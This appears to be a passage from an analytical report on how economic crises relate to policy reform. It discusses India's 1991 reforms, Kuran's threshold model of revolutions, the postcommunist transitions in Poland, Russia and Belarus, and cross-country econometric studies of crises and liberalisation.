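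Mukherji (2013) compares the two crises in *Ideas, interests, and the tipping point* and concludes that the shocks affected policy without determining its course. He argues that ideas inside the state changed slowly until they reached a tipping point. This explains the content of the 1991 reforms well, but his 2014 claim that the crisis was not why India changed course goes too far, because reformers had been influential throughout the 1980s and had still mostly failed. In the terms introduced earlier, the 1991 crisis was the permissive condition and the officials' plan was the productive one. In 1966 India also had a crisis, but its government had no reform plan with broad support.

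The crisis did not determine the plan, either. Mukherji argues that import substitution caused the crisis by keeping productivity low while demands on the budget grew. Rodrik (1996) disputes this kind of argument in *Understanding Economic Policy Reform*, pointing out that India had some of the most restrictive trade policies in the world but escaped the debt crisis that struck many developing countries in 1982 because it kept its spending under control. If he is right, the government could have dealt with the 1991 emergency by cutting its deficit and devaluing, without changing industrial licensing.

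### Waiting for somebody else to pay

Economists have two well-known explanations of why countries delay reforms that would leave them better off overall. *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (Alesina and Drazen, 1989) describes a war of attrition. Everyone knows the government must close its deficit, but whichever group gives in first will bear most of the cost. Each group therefore waits, hoping another is suffering more and will give in sooner.

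Casella and Eichengreen (1996), in *Can Foreign Aid Accelerate Stabilisation?*, use a simpler version with two groups. For every rupee the government has to raise each year, each group pays half a rupee during the dispute and loses a further θ to inflation and other disruption. After a settlement, the group that gave in pays a share α of each rupee for ever, where α is more than half, and the other pays the rest. Let r be the interest rate and p the chance, per year, that the rival is about to give in. A group keeps waiting as long as

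p × (2α − 1) / r > θ + 1/2 − α

The left side is the expected gain from holding out, since the winner saves 2α − 1 every year from then on. The right side is the loss from waiting another year. No group knows its rival's θ, but as time passes, each learns that the other can bear more than it had hoped, until waiting no longer seems worthwhile.

Suppose the loser will pay three-quarters of the cost, the interest rate is 5%, and a group's loss from delay, θ, is 1. The group will hold out as long as it thinks its rival has more than a 7.5% chance per year of giving in. If a crisis doubles θ, that chance has to exceed 17.5%. If each group believes its rival's θ is equally likely to be anywhere between half and one and a half times its own, it holds out for about 7.3 years when θ is 1 and 3.2 years when θ is 2. A more equal split of the cost also shortens the delay. If the loser pays only 60%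 and θ is 1, the group holds out for about two and a half years.

Casella and Eichengreen find that foreign aid brings reform forward if it is announced early and paid quickly, because groups then lose less by giving in. Late aid delays reform, because groups that have already held out for a long time prefer to wait for the money.

### Winners who do not know they will win

Fernandez and Rodrik (1991), in *Resistance to Reform*, show that voters can reject a useful reform even if nobody is trying to shift the cost onto others. In an example Rodrik gave later, a reform would give 51 of 100 voters 5 zlotys each and cost the other 49 one zloty each, for a net gain of 206 zlotys. If everyone knew whether they would gain or lose, the reform would pass by 51 votes to 49.

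Now suppose that only 49 of the winners know who they are. The other 51 voters know that two of them will gain and 49 will lose, but not which. Each therefore expects

(2 × 5 − 49 × 1) / 51 = −0.76

All 51 vote against, and the reform fails by 51 votes to 49. Nobody has made a mistake or been especially cautious.

The 49 sure winners could promise to compensate the others. But once the reform has passed, two more people learn that they have won, and the new majority of 51 has no reason to keep the promise.

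Uncertainty can also help a bad reform pass, if enough people wrongly expect to benefit. But voters then find out how the reform has affected them and can reverse it. When they reject a reform, they don't find out how it would have affected them, so they will probably reject it again. This difference creates a bias towards existing policy. Fernandez and Rodrik use it to explain why businesses in South Korea, Chile and Turkey opposed freer trade beforehand and defended it afterwards.

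### Which model fits which crisis

Status quo bias fits 1966 better. Future exporters and workers in firms that did not yet exist stood to gain from freer trade but could not have known it, while those who stood to lose import licences knew what was at stake. The fit is imperfect, partly because the government did adopt the reform. Also, people in the model reverse a reform after learning that it has hurt them, but Indians learned little about looser import controls in 1966 because drought and the shortfall in aid hid any effects.

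The war-of-attrition model fits 1991 better. Reform had stalled in the 1980s while protected firms and unions resisted the losses it would bring them. When reserves fell to two weeks' worth of imports, waiting became very expensive for industrialists, and they stopped resisting. But Alesina and Drazen expect a settlement when one side wins a clear political victory, which the 1991 election did not provide. They say their argument extends beyond deficits to any policy change that greatly affects who gains and who loses. Yet the government could probably have ended the reserve shortage without abolishing factory licences, so the model does not explain why it abolished them.

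Rodrik's account of how reformers use a crisis fills this gap. Lower tariffs mostly move money between groups. He estimates that removing a 50% tariff shifts five pesos between people for every peso it adds to national income, given plausible values for the volume of imports and how they respond to prices. Few politicians would want to fight over that in normal times. But if they combine the tariff cut with measures that end a crisis and raise everyone's income by 10%, the ratio falls below one. Interest groups might prefer the crisis measures without the trade reform, but the government does not offer them separately. Rodrik had countries with very high inflation in mind. India's inflation was only about 16%, but its shortage of foreign currency served the same purpose.

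### What the 1991 reforms left alone

Trade unions accepted lower tariffs and foreign investment, but they fought the "exit policy", which would have made it easier to close factories and dismiss workers. Nationwide strikes in November 1991 and June 1992 stopped work in coal mines, steel plants, ports and banks, and the government gave way. Firms with 100 or more workers still needed official permission to lay off workers. Parliament raised the threshold to 300 in 2020, but the change took effect only in November 2025.

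Both models help explain this. The currency shortage had made protection costly for industrialists, but it gave workers with secure jobs no new reason to give up that security. These workers also knew what they would lose under looser rules, while the people firms might then hire could not know that they would be the ones to benefit.

The state telephone monopoly also outlived the crisis. A government committee had recommended private competition in March 1991, but the communications minister opposed it. The government opened mobile services in 1992 and ordinary telephone services in 1994. The telecommunications department kept setting terms for its own competitors until parliament created a regulator in 1997 and strengthened the rules in 2000. Mukherji calls this a layered process, and it is closer to the gradual change that Mahoney and Thelen describe than to the events of July 1991.

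Farming and land changed least. Farmers are a large and well-organised group of voters, and Mukherji (2016) notes that in many states they do not pay for electricity. The government kept acquiring land under an 1894 colonial law until 2013, when parliament replaced it with one that gave landowners more protection. In 2020 Narendra Modi's government, which had the secure majority Rao had lacked, passed three laws to free the trade in farm produce. Farmers camped outside Delhi in protest for a year, and parliament repealed all three laws.

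## Poland, Russia and Belarus after communism

By the end of 1989, communist parties across eastern Europe had given up their monopoly on power, and two years later the Soviet Union broke up. The new governments inherited economies in which the state owned nearly all industry and officials set most prices. Poland moved quickly to a market economy and kept it. Russia freed most prices in 1992 but left other reforms unfinished, which allowed insiders to grow rich. Belarus reformed little, and after 1994 a new president restored much of the state's control.

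India's political system survived the crisis of 1991, but the communist systems in Poland, Russia and Belarus collapsed. A technological shock usually leaves the government and everyone else who can block a new law in place, so the events of 1989–91 can't show whether a technology could dislodge them. The collapses are better evidence about what happens after a regime falls, because the three countries lost the same kind of regime within about two years and ended up with very different institutions.

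### Why 1989 was a surprise

The Soviet Politburo did not discuss Germany on 9 November 1989, the day the Berlin Wall opened, according to a review of new histories in The New York Review of Books. The economist Timur Kuran had already offered an explanation of why revolutions surprise people in *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), a paper he presented in March 1988, and one of his cases was Iran. A CIA study in September 1977, 16 months before the shah fled, found Iran to be an island of stability. In the spring of 1978 even Ayatollah Khomeini privately told associates that the shah would survive the unrest. Kuran extended the argument to eastern Europe in *Now out of Never* (1991).

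His explanation is that people hide their political opinions when the opposition looks weak, which he calls preference falsification. Each person weighs how others will treat them for taking a side against the discomfort of pretending. They ignore the effect on the country, since one person's choice hardly changes it. Let S be the share of society, weighted by influence, that a person expects to back the opposition. Let x, between 0 and 1, be how far that person privately prefers the opposition. They back it openly if

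F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

F is the reward other people give someone for siding with the opposition, and f is the reward for siding with the government. Each grows with the size of that side. N is the satisfaction of being honest.

Suppose F(S) = S, N(x) = x, and the reward for backing the government is a × (1 − S), where a is the government's power to reward and punish. Someone with an x of 0.9 joins the opposition once it has more than 40% of society if a is 2, but more than 10% if a is 1. A government that loses some of this power can therefore face a revolt even if nobody likes it less than before.

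A person's threshold is the share of people who must already be protesting before they join. Kuran gives the example of ten people whose thresholds are 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 100%. The person with a threshold of 0 protests alone, and 10% is too few to bring in anyone else. Suppose one person then has a bad day at a government office and their threshold drops from 20 to 10%. They join, which brings the crowd to 20%, enough for the next person. Each new protester brings in another until 90% are protesting, and only the person with a threshold of 100% stays at home.

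The table adds two variations.

| Change | Thresholds (%) | Share protesting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0, 20, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 10% |
| One threshold falls from 20 to 10 | 0, 10, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 90% |
| The same fall, but the next person needs 30 | 0, 10, 30, 30, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 100 | 20% |
| Six people's thresholds fall to 20 | 0, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, 100 | 10% |

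In the last row, most of the population has become much more willing to revolt, but the crowd is no larger, so an observer counting protesters would see no change. The third row is nearly identical to the second, yet the protest dies out. Nobody can observe thresholds in advance, so Kuran can explain why such surprises happen but not predict the next one. He points out that people speak freely afterwards about grievances they had hidden, which gives historians plenty of material to make the revolution look inevitable.

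Events in Leipzig, in East Germany, look much like the second row. A few thousand people marched there on a Monday in late September 1989, about 70,000 on 9 October, when the police held their fire, and several hundred thousand by the end of October. The political scientist Susanne Lohmann studied five cycles of these protests between 1989 and 1991. According to *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), she argues that onlookers learned from each march how widespread the discontent was. In Kuran's slightly different account, a larger crowd mainly makes it safer and more rewarding to join. Both probably happened at once in Leipzig.

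Kuran's model fits Poland less well. Solidarity, an independent trade union, had attracted around ten million members in 1980–81, so Poles' dislike of their government was well known. They were much less sure whether Moscow would tolerate a change of regime, having seen Soviet tanks crush Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. In *Problems of Democratic Transition and Consolidation*, the political scientists Linz and Stepan note that economic stagnation and weak legitimacy had existed across the region long before 1989, so they cannot by themselves explain why the regimes fell so quickly one after another. Mikhail Gorbachev's unwillingness to send troops helps explain the speed. It would have lowered thresholds everywhere at once, which is compatible with Kuran's model but makes the trigger much larger than one person's bad experience. Gorbachev did not intend the result, and *Demise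 of the Soviet Bloc* concludes that the main participants did not foresee the full effect of their actions.

### Poland's programme of 1990

Poland's communist leaders opened talks with Solidarity in February 1989 and agreed to a partly free election. In June Solidarity won every seat it could contest in the lower house and 99 of the 100 in the Senate. Tadeusz Mazowiecki became prime minister in August, leading the first noncommunist government in eastern Europe since the 1940s. Shops were empty when he took over, and prices rose by about 55% in October alone.

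Poland's finance minister was Leszek Balcerowicz, an economist who had put together a team of colleagues in the 1970s and later advised Solidarity. Parliament passed his programme in late December 1989, and it took effect on 1 January 1990. The government stopped controlling about 90% of prices and cut subsidies. It also opened foreign trade and let firms buy dollars freely at a fixed rate, so that Polish monopolies had to compete with imports. To stop higher prices from feeding into wages and back into prices, it tightened credit and put a heavy tax on firms that raised pay too quickly. Prices rose by nearly 80% in January but by only about 4% in March. Output fell by about 12% in 1990 and 7% in 1991, then began to grow in 1992.

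Balcerowicz hurried because he expected the opportunity to be brief. In *Understanding Postcommunist Transitions* (1994), he calls it a period of "extraordinary politics", a short time after a political breakthrough when people are unusually willing to accept hardship for the common good, and parties and lobbies have not yet organised. Ordinary politics then returns, and each measure has to survive bargaining among interest groups. Balcerowicz again described using a narrow window in an interview with Wellisz in *Window of Opportunity*.

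Events in Poland mostly support him. The lower house approved the programme within about two weeks, even though communists and their former allies, who owed their seats to the deal with Solidarity, still held a majority. In November 1990 Mazowiecki came third in the presidential election, behind a businessman who had been almost unknown a few months earlier. The election of October 1991 put 29 parties into the lower house. The mass privatisation of large firms, which the government had left for later, did not start until 1995.

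But painful reform does not seem to require a honeymoon. The political scientist Joel Hellman (1998), in *Winners Take All*, reports that postcommunist governments were as likely to start programmes against inflation just before an election as just after winning one. Hungary and Lithuania adopted tough programmes after socialist parties won power from reformers. In Poland, too, the former communists won the election of September 1993 and governed until 1997. They slowed large-scale privatisation but kept free prices, open trade and most of the other reforms.

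### Russia's unfinished reform

In November 1991 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's president, received the power to reform the economy by decree for a year. His deputy prime minister, Yegor Gaidar, freed most prices on 2 January 1992, and they more than tripled that month. The plan resembled Poland's, but the government kept control of energy prices. The central bank answered to parliament, and from the summer it lent freely to struggling state firms. Inflation averaged about 1,500% that year. In December parliament forced Gaidar out.

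Privatisation went ahead without him. Citizens received vouchers to exchange for shares. Managers and workers could buy a majority of their own firm cheaply, which usually left the managers in charge. In 1995 a few banks lent the government money against its shares in large oil and metal companies. When the government did not repay, the banks sold the shares at auctions they ran themselves, mostly to their own affiliates at low prices.

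Reform of this kind can make a few people very rich. Suppose a manager can buy oil at home for $1 a barrel and sell it abroad for $19. If the state has opened exports but still controls the domestic price, he makes $18 a barrel. He could not have made this profit before exports opened, and he will lose it when the domestic price rises to $19. So he has good reason to support opening exports and to block freeing the domestic price. Hellman describes similar gains in banking, where managers obtained cheap state credit meant to keep factories running and lent it out at high interest.

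### Belarus before and after 1994

Belarus became independent when the Soviet Union collapsed, but the same people stayed in government. Communist Party members had won most seats in the parliament elected in 1990, which sat until 1995, and the prime minister, Vyacheslav Kebich, had also taken office under Soviet rule. His government freed many prices in 1992, largely because Belarus shared a currency with Russia and could not otherwise keep its shops stocked. The government sold few state firms and printed money to support the rest.

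In July 1994 Alexander Lukashenko, a former state farm director who had campaigned against corruption, won the presidency of Belarus with about 80% of the vote. He tightened price controls, stopped most privatisation and in 1997 gave the state a veto over decisions in companies it had partly sold. The old economic order had mostly survived when he took office, and he restored much of what had gone. After a disputed referendum in November 1996, he replaced parliament with one he could control. Political power, however, went to the new presidency and did not return to the Communist Party.

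The table compares the three countries. Inflation is the average for the year, and the private-sector shares are estimates by the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development (EBRD).

| | Poland | Russia | Belarus |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Highest inflation** | 586% in 1990 | About 1,500% in 1992 | About 2,200% in 1994 |
| **Inflation in 1996** | 20% | 48% | 53% |
| **Output in 1993–94, as a share of the late-1980s level (Hellman)** | 88% | 57% | 73% |
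| **Year output regained its 1989 level** | 1996 | About 2007 | About 2003 |
| **Private share of the economy, 1994** | 55% | 50% | 15% |
| **Private share of the economy, 1999** | 65% | 70% | 20% |

Poland's programme began within four months of the new government taking office and was largely in force ten years later, so it was rapid and lasting. Russia's free prices and private ownership also came quickly and lasted. By 1999 a larger share of the economy was private in Russia than in Poland, so the two countries differed less in how much the state had sold than in who got the assets and under what rules.

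### Winners who stopped reform

Economists had expected the people hurt by reform to turn against it. They thought reform would cause unemployment and higher prices before it brought any benefits, so voters would punish the reformers and the next government would undo the reforms. Many advisers concluded that reformers needed protection from voters for the first few years.

Hellman tested this on 19 postcommunist countries, leaving out six that had been at war. He divided them into four groups by a World Bank index of how far each had freed prices and trade and opened business to private firms. To measure partial reform, he calculated the variance of each country's EBRD scores, which run from 1 to 4, across nine areas such as privatisation, banking and competition policy. The variance is zero if a country has the same score in every area, whether it has reformed everything or nothing, and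 high if it has, for example, sold its factories but left its banks unreformed.

| Group average | Advanced | High intermediate | Low intermediate | Slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Number of countries** | 5, including Poland | 6, including Estonia | 4, including Russia | 4, including Belarus |
| **Changes of chief executive by 1995** | 3.6 | 3.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| **Unevenness of reform (variance)** | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.17 |
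| **Rise in income inequality (Gini coefficient)** | 18% | 43% | 53% | 30% |
| **Output in 1993–94, as a share of the late-1980s level** | 83% | 65% | 57% | 72% |

The governments that voters could most easily remove reformed the most. Voters threw out reformers in six of the 11 countries in the first two groups, but the new governments kept nearly all the reforms. Hellman counts only two slight reversals in any country up to 1994, in Bulgaria and Slovakia. His figures also show Poland's score for private business falling from 0.9 to 0.7 in 1993, but this may be a misprint, since some other entries exceed the index's maximum of 1.

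Hellman concludes that the main opponents of further reform were its early winners. Besides exporters and managers, they included bankers who profited from inflation and local officials who kept competitors out of their regions. They wanted reform to stop where their profits were highest, though they rarely wanted the old system back. They were few and each had a lot at stake, so they were easier to organise than the millions who bore the costs.

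If Hellman is right, the remedy is to give the losers more say. He found that a country's progress in reform correlated with its political rights (0.78) and with the number of parties sharing power (0.72). This conflicts in part with the view of Balcerowicz, who wanted to act before other groups could organise. But the two also agree in part, because a government that frees prices, trade and credit together leaves fewer gaps for anyone to exploit.

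The evidence is weaker than it looks from the averages. Hellman acknowledges that he has no direct measure of the winners' power. The slow group's fairly mild loss of output depends heavily on Uzbekistan, which at 89% did better than Poland. Without Uzbekistan, the group's average falls from 72% to 66%, about the same as the high intermediate group's. Belarus and Ukraine each changed leaders twice, and their governments lasted about as long as those of the advanced reformers, yet both countries reformed very little. The more democratic countries were also closer to western Europe, which could have encouraged both democracy and reform.

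Russia is his strongest example. Its Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality in which 0 means everyone has the same income, doubled from 24 to 48. The richest fifth's share of income rose by 20 percentage points, more than in any other country with data. *The Rigidity of the Russian Partial Reform Equilibrium* (Mård, 2018) describes a mixture of liberal and illiberal policies that was still entrenched two decades later. The original winners cannot fully explain this, because by then Vladimir Putin had jailed or exiled several of them and given control of their companies to the state or to associates.

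*Perils of Polarization* offers a rival explanation based on the war of attrition described in the previous section. Anticommunists tried to introduce markets quickly, and traditional ex-communists tried to do it gradually. Where neither side could impose its plan, policy was incoherent and growth was slow. The explanation fits Russia in 1992 and 1993, when President Yeltsin and parliament fought until he sent tanks against the parliament building. It fits the auctions of 1995 less well, because the government handed assets to bankers who supported it. But Yeltsin needed those bankers to beat a communist in the 1996 election, so polarisation may have increased the winners' power.

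### Fast or gradual reform

Poland's programme became the best-known example of "shock therapy", in which a government frees prices and trade all at once and cuts spending and credit to stop inflation. Supporters point out that Poland had the mildest recession among Hellman's advanced reformers and the earliest recovery in the region. In *Balcerowicz: rapid and radical reformers done best*, the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank in London, reports Balcerowicz's conclusion that more extensive reforms also brought lower inflation, better health and a smaller rise in earnings inequality. He was judging a policy he had designed, but Hellman's figures also show that inequality rose less where reforms were more extensive.

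Critics of fast reform can cite the same figures. Hungary explicitly chose gradual reform, and its output in 1993–94 was 81% of the earlier level, the same as in the Czech Republic, which had moved much faster. Slovenia, another cautious reformer, was at 84%. Hellman's data are better evidence for extensive reform than for fast reform. Even Poland was slow to privatise large firms, and much of its private sector consisted of new businesses.

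Both supporters and critics of rapid reform cite Russia as evidence. Supporters say Russia never had shock therapy, because the central bank kept lending and the state kept energy cheap. Joseph Stiglitz, then chief economist of the World Bank, argued in 1999 that Russia had privatised before it had courts and regulators able to protect shareholders, so new owners found it easier to strip their companies than to improve them. These arguments concern different policies, and both are plausible. A government can free prices overnight, and delay gives insiders time to profit. Building courts takes years, so selling all state companies at once carries a risk that freeing prices does not.

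The transition caused severe hardship. Registered unemployment in Poland reached 16% in 1993, compared with about 1% in Russia and Belarus, where the figures were misleadingly low because many firms kept workers on the books without paying them. Life expectancy for Russian men fell from about 64 years in 1990 to under 58 in 1994, while in Poland it rose by about a year. David Stuckler, Lawrence King and Martin McKee estimated in *The Lancet* in 2009 that mass privatisation had raised death rates among working-age men by about 13%. John Earle and Scott Gehlbach replied the next year that the effect disappeared once they corrected the measure of privatisation and allowed for each country's existing trend. Men's life expectancy also fell by about three years in Belarus, which had privatised very little, so privatisation cannot have been the only cause.

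China is the strongest case for gradual reform. From 1978 it let farming households sell what they grew above a quota. In the 1980s it extended this to industry, where factories delivered a planned amount at the official price and sold the rest at the market price. This dual-track system protected people who depended on the plan while giving firms a reason to produce more, and the economy grew by nearly 10% a year. The leadership announced in 1988 that it would free most prices, but backed down when people rushed to buy up goods.

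But gradual reform was easier in China than it would have been in Russia. About 70% of Chinese workers were in farming in 1978, and they could move into new workshops and factories without anyone closing an old one. In Russia only about one in seven workers farmed, and most of the others already worked for the state. Vietnam, also largely rural, freed most of its prices in 1989 and kept growing, so the structure of an economy may matter more than the speed of reform.

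China also had a ruling party that could still enforce its decisions. Under dual pricing, officials made fortunes by buying at one price and selling at the other, as Hellman would expect, and anger at this helped bring protesters onto the streets in 1989. The party survived and unified most prices in the early 1990s. In *Why Communism Did Not Collapse*, Dimitrov counts China among the five communist regimes that outlived 1989–91, while ten fell. The volume attributes the survival of the five largely to their ability to adapt their institutions. Gaidar had no ruling party that could enforce his decisions. By January 1992 the Soviet planning system had stopped working, and he could not have reformed it slowly.

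### Explaining the three outcomes

Poland started with some advantages. Private farmers had kept about three-quarters of the land, Solidarity had a decade of experience, and communism had lasted some 45 years, compared with more than 70 in Russia. Starting conditions explain less about Belarus. It was one of the more prosperous Soviet republics, with an educated workforce and a border with Poland. Neighbouring Lithuania had also been part of the Soviet planning system and depended just as heavily on Russian fuel, yet by 1994 it had freed nearly all its prices and sold much of its industry. Lithuania's output fell to 44% of its earlier level, while that of Belarus fell only to 73%, so Lithuania's reforms cannot be explained by reform being easier there.

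The political scientist M. Steven Fish found in 1998 that the result of a country's first competitive election predicted its later economic reform better than its wealth or dominant religion. Anticommunists took over the government in Poland in 1989 and won in Lithuania in 1990, while in Belarus the old officials stayed in office. Russia was in between, because Yeltsin appointed new economic ministers but kept a Soviet-era parliament and did not call an early election in autumn 1991, when he would probably have won it.

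The old elite did not have to stay out of office permanently. Former communists were back in office in Lithuania by 1992 and in Poland by 1993, but by then thousands of private firms existed and their owners voted. This explanation raises the question of why anticommunists won in some places and not in others. Lithuania had been independent between the world wars and had a mass movement to restore that independence, while Belarus had no movement of similar size. Starting conditions may therefore have mattered mostly through their effect on politics.

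Poland began its reform programme in January 1990. European leaders first promised membership of the European Union to the region's countries, if they met certain conditions, in June 1993. The prospect of joining therefore cannot explain why Poland started its reforms. It better explains why later governments did not reverse them. Any Polish party that wanted to restore state control after 1993 would have had to give up membership, which Poland obtained in 2004. The EU made no such offer to Russia or Belarus, and Lukashenko could rely on cheap Russian oil and gas instead.

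The offer of EU membership did not produce reform on its own. Bulgaria and Romania received the same promise as Poland in 1993, but both put off much of the reform until elections in 1996 and 1997 brought new governments to power.

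## Economic crises and reform across many countries

Poland in 1990 and India in 1991 both reformed during an economic crisis, and there are many similar cases. Fidrmuc and Mayes, in *Crises, Reforms and Ideology*, cite China, where Deng Xiaoping began to open the economy in 1978, after the disasters of the Great Leap Forward and the Cultural Revolution. The belief that crises cause reform became widespread. The usual argument is the war of attrition described earlier, in which a crisis makes delay so damaging that the groups blocking a reform give in.

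A list of reforms that followed crises can't show whether crises cause reform, because it leaves out the crises that led to no reform. Since the 1990s, economists have tested the idea on large samples of countries. Mahmalat and Curran (2018), in *Do Crises Induce Reform?*, reviewed 19 of these studies and found that they often contradict one another. The studies cover bank failures, debt defaults, inflation and recessions, so they provide only indirect evidence about technological shocks.

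### Extreme inflation

The best early evidence for the belief comes from countries with runaway inflation. In *Do Crises Induce Reform?*, Easterly and Drazen (2001) ask why governments wait to act until conditions are terrible, when bad conditions should be reason enough. Their question leads to a testable prediction that countries in an extreme crisis should later do better than countries in a moderate one.

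Easterly and Drazen used data up to 1996 on between 84 and 169 countries, depending on the measure. They grouped countries by inflation rate and looked at each group's median rate five years later. The countries that had started with extreme inflation then had lower inflation than those that had started with moderately high inflation. They found the same pattern for the black-market premium, which is how much more foreign currency costs on the black market than at the official rate. They found no such pattern for budget deficits, deficits in trade and other foreign payments, or falling income per person.

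The inflation result is persuasive because the worst countries ended up with lower inflation than the moderate ones. Extreme inflation usually comes down eventually, but a simple drift back to normal would have left the worst countries somewhat above the moderate ones. However, Mahmalat (2020) points out in *Fractionalization, Crises, and Reform* that the pattern appears only when inflation exceeds about 1,000% a year, which few countries ever reach. Easterly and Drazen also infer reform from later performance, not from observed policy changes. On that measure Belarus would count as a success because its inflation fell steeply after 1994, even though Lukashenko was restoring state control at the time.

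Foreign aid may help explain why other crises had less effect. Bruno and Easterly, in *Inflation's Children* (1996), compared countries that could not pay their foreign debts. Those with high inflation reformed more and recovered better than those with low inflation. The low-inflation countries received more aid, which may have weakened their incentive to reform.

### Political and economic crises

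Campos, Hsiao and Nugent asked whether political crises matter more for reform than economic ones. They first reported their results in *Crises, What Crises?* (2006), and their 2010 version covers about 100 countries from 1960 to 2000. They measured economic crises by the largest one-year fall in output, the number of years of currency crisis and the balance of payments. They measured political crises by revolutions and assassinations, how long the regime had lasted, and how fragmented politics was. They defined reform as freer trade or looser labour laws.

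Political crises predicted reform better than economic crises did. They were associated with more trade liberalisation, though often with less labour reform. Economic crises had weak or no effects, and sometimes went with less reform. In Latin America, economic crises seemed to affect reform, but the effect disappeared once Campos and his co-authors included political crises in the analysis.

According to Mahmalat, Aaron Tornell's 1998 study of trade reform in 108 countries estimated the probability of reform at 27% after an economic crisis alone and 60% when drastic political change came with it. Tornell counted a fall of more than 18% in income per person, measured in dollars, as a crisis, and a rise of more than 7% in trade as a share of national income could count as reform. A collapsing currency can produce both without any change in the law. This could inflate both probabilities, but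 it doesn't obviously explain the gap between them.

If reform depends on political change, the war of attrition may be the wrong explanation. A new government might carry out reforms that the old one would never have accepted. Mahmalat notes that studies which average reform over several years cannot separate the two explanations, since the crisis and the change of government may fall within the same period.

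### Financial crises in democracies and autocracies

*Policies in Hard Times* (Gokmen, Nannicini and colleagues, 2021) covers 70 countries from 1973 to 2006. Its 306 crises include bank runs and major bank rescues, inflation of at least 20% a year, and defaults on domestic or foreign debt. It measures reform with seven IMF indices, each running from 0 for heavy state control to 1 for an open market.

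Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares how a country's score changes after a crisis with how scores change over the same years in countries that are not in the aftermath of one. The equation is

Y = α + β × PostCrisis + ρ + γ + ε

Y is a country's score in a given year. PostCrisis is 1 in the year a crisis begins and the four years after it, and 0 otherwise. The term ρ removes permanent differences between countries, γ removes changes that affected every country in the same year, α is a constant and ε is the unexplained remainder. If the scores of countries with and without a crisis would otherwise have moved in parallel, β is the average effect of a crisis.

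| Estimated change in score (β) | All countries | Democracies | Autocracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Farming** | +0.012 | +0.005 | −0.014 |
| **Tariffs** | +0.004 | +0.014 | +0.012 |
| **Payments for foreign trade** | −0.040* | −0.022 | −0.072* |
| **Telecoms and electricity** | −0.013 | −0.014 | −0.012 |
| **Banking** | −0.036* | −0.019 | −0.077* |
| **Securities markets** | −0.021 | −0.004 | −0.064* |
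| **Movement of capital across borders** | −0.050* | −0.028 | −0.080* |

*An asterisk marks estimates that differ from zero at the 5% level.*

Gokmen and colleagues conclude that autocracies reverse reforms after a crisis, while democracies reform neither more nor less than before. In autocracies, the banking score fell by 17% of the average score for all countries. These findings do not support the belief that crises cause liberalisation.

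For democracies, the banking estimate leans towards reversal. Its standard error implies a 95% range from a fall of about 0.045 to a rise of about 0.006, which rules out a large increase in reform but not a moderate reversal. The contrast between the two kinds of regime is clear only for banking. In the other areas, a rough calculation from the standard errors suggests that it could be due to chance.

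Gokmen and colleagues think that autocrats who fear being overthrown protect favoured businesses. In democracies, they suggest, voters and foreign lenders press for different policies, so policy stalls. After a crisis, democracies were about 12 percentage points more likely to be under an IMF programme, and autocracies showed no such rise, so autocrats faced less outside pressure to open their markets. In an earlier version of the paper, Gokmen, Onorato and colleagues (2019) separated the crises by type and found that the reversals in the full sample followed inflation and debt crises but not banking crises.

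### Reversal and recovery

*Financial crises and liberalization* (Saka, Campos and colleagues, 2020) follows financial policy in 94 countries from 1973 to 2015, a period with 105 banking crises, 121 currency crises and 38 government debt crises. It compares each country's openness in the five years from the start of a crisis with the five years before it. On a scale from 0 to 1, where the average was 0.58, openness fell by about 0.03. It fell by 0.064 after debt crises, 0.036 after currency crises and 0.021 after banking crises. Because the comparison stops five years after a crisis starts, it cannot show whether the reversal lasts.

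*Financial Crises and Liberalization* then traces what happened year by year after a banking crisis. The score immediately fell by about 0.02, stayed low for about three years, and caught up with other countries' scores after five or six. Governments that took over failing banks sold them again within about six years on average. Norway's government nationalised most of the country's banking system in the early 1990s and later sold much of it. Some sales took much longer. Britain rescued Royal Bank of Scotland in 2008 and sold its last shares in 2025. A later version of the paper reports that markets had returned to their pre-crisis openness after a decade. In this report's terms, the typical bank takeover is a rapid change followed by restoration.

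Results from other samples are mixed. Stocker (2016), in *Crisis facilitates policy change, not liberalization*, examined 69 countries from 2000 to 2010. Banking, inflation and domestic debt crises lowered an index of economic freedom, while foreign debt crises were associated with a slight rise. Mitchell, in *Do crises produce liberalization or more statism?*, quotes an IMF study's finding that crises led to major labour and product market reforms in advanced economies. That finding need not contradict Gokmen and colleagues, who did not measure labour laws. However, Vincenzo Galasso found no link between crises and either kind of reform in 25 rich countries between 1975 and 2008. Aizenman, Ito and colleagues (2025), in *Global Shocks, Institutional Development, and Trade Restrictions*, studied economic recovery, not reform, in 101 economies through the 2008 crisis and Covid-19.

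### Circular reasoning and other objections

The belief that a severe enough crisis leads to reform can be defended against any evidence, because when a country in crisis doesn't reform, believers can say the crisis is not yet severe enough. Rodrik made a related objection in 1996. He argued that a crisis is an extreme failure of policy, so reform after a crisis is no more surprising than smoke after fire.

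Researchers can avoid circular reasoning by defining a crisis before they look for reform, but then they have to choose a threshold. Abiad and Mody counted inflation above 50% as a crisis and found no effect on financial reform. Agnello and colleagues used the same kind of reform data with a threshold of 20% and did find an effect. Mahmalat and Curran object to any fixed threshold, because what people regard as a crisis depends on what they are used to. They are probably right, but their remedy could make the reasoning circular again if researchers judge how serious people thought a crisis was by whether they demanded reform. Surveys or speeches from before the reform would be better evidence.

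The way researchers select cases can have a similar effect. Mahmalat writes that Bruno and Easterly compared countries that had high inflation and then stabilised with countries that never had it. That comparison leaves out countries where high inflation continued. Another study found that a downturn had preceded about 80% of privatisation efforts in 24 developing countries. The significance of that figure depends on how often downturns occur. In the data of Gokmen and colleagues, 56% of observations fall in the year a crisis began or the next four, so most reforms in their sample would follow a crisis even if crises had no effect.

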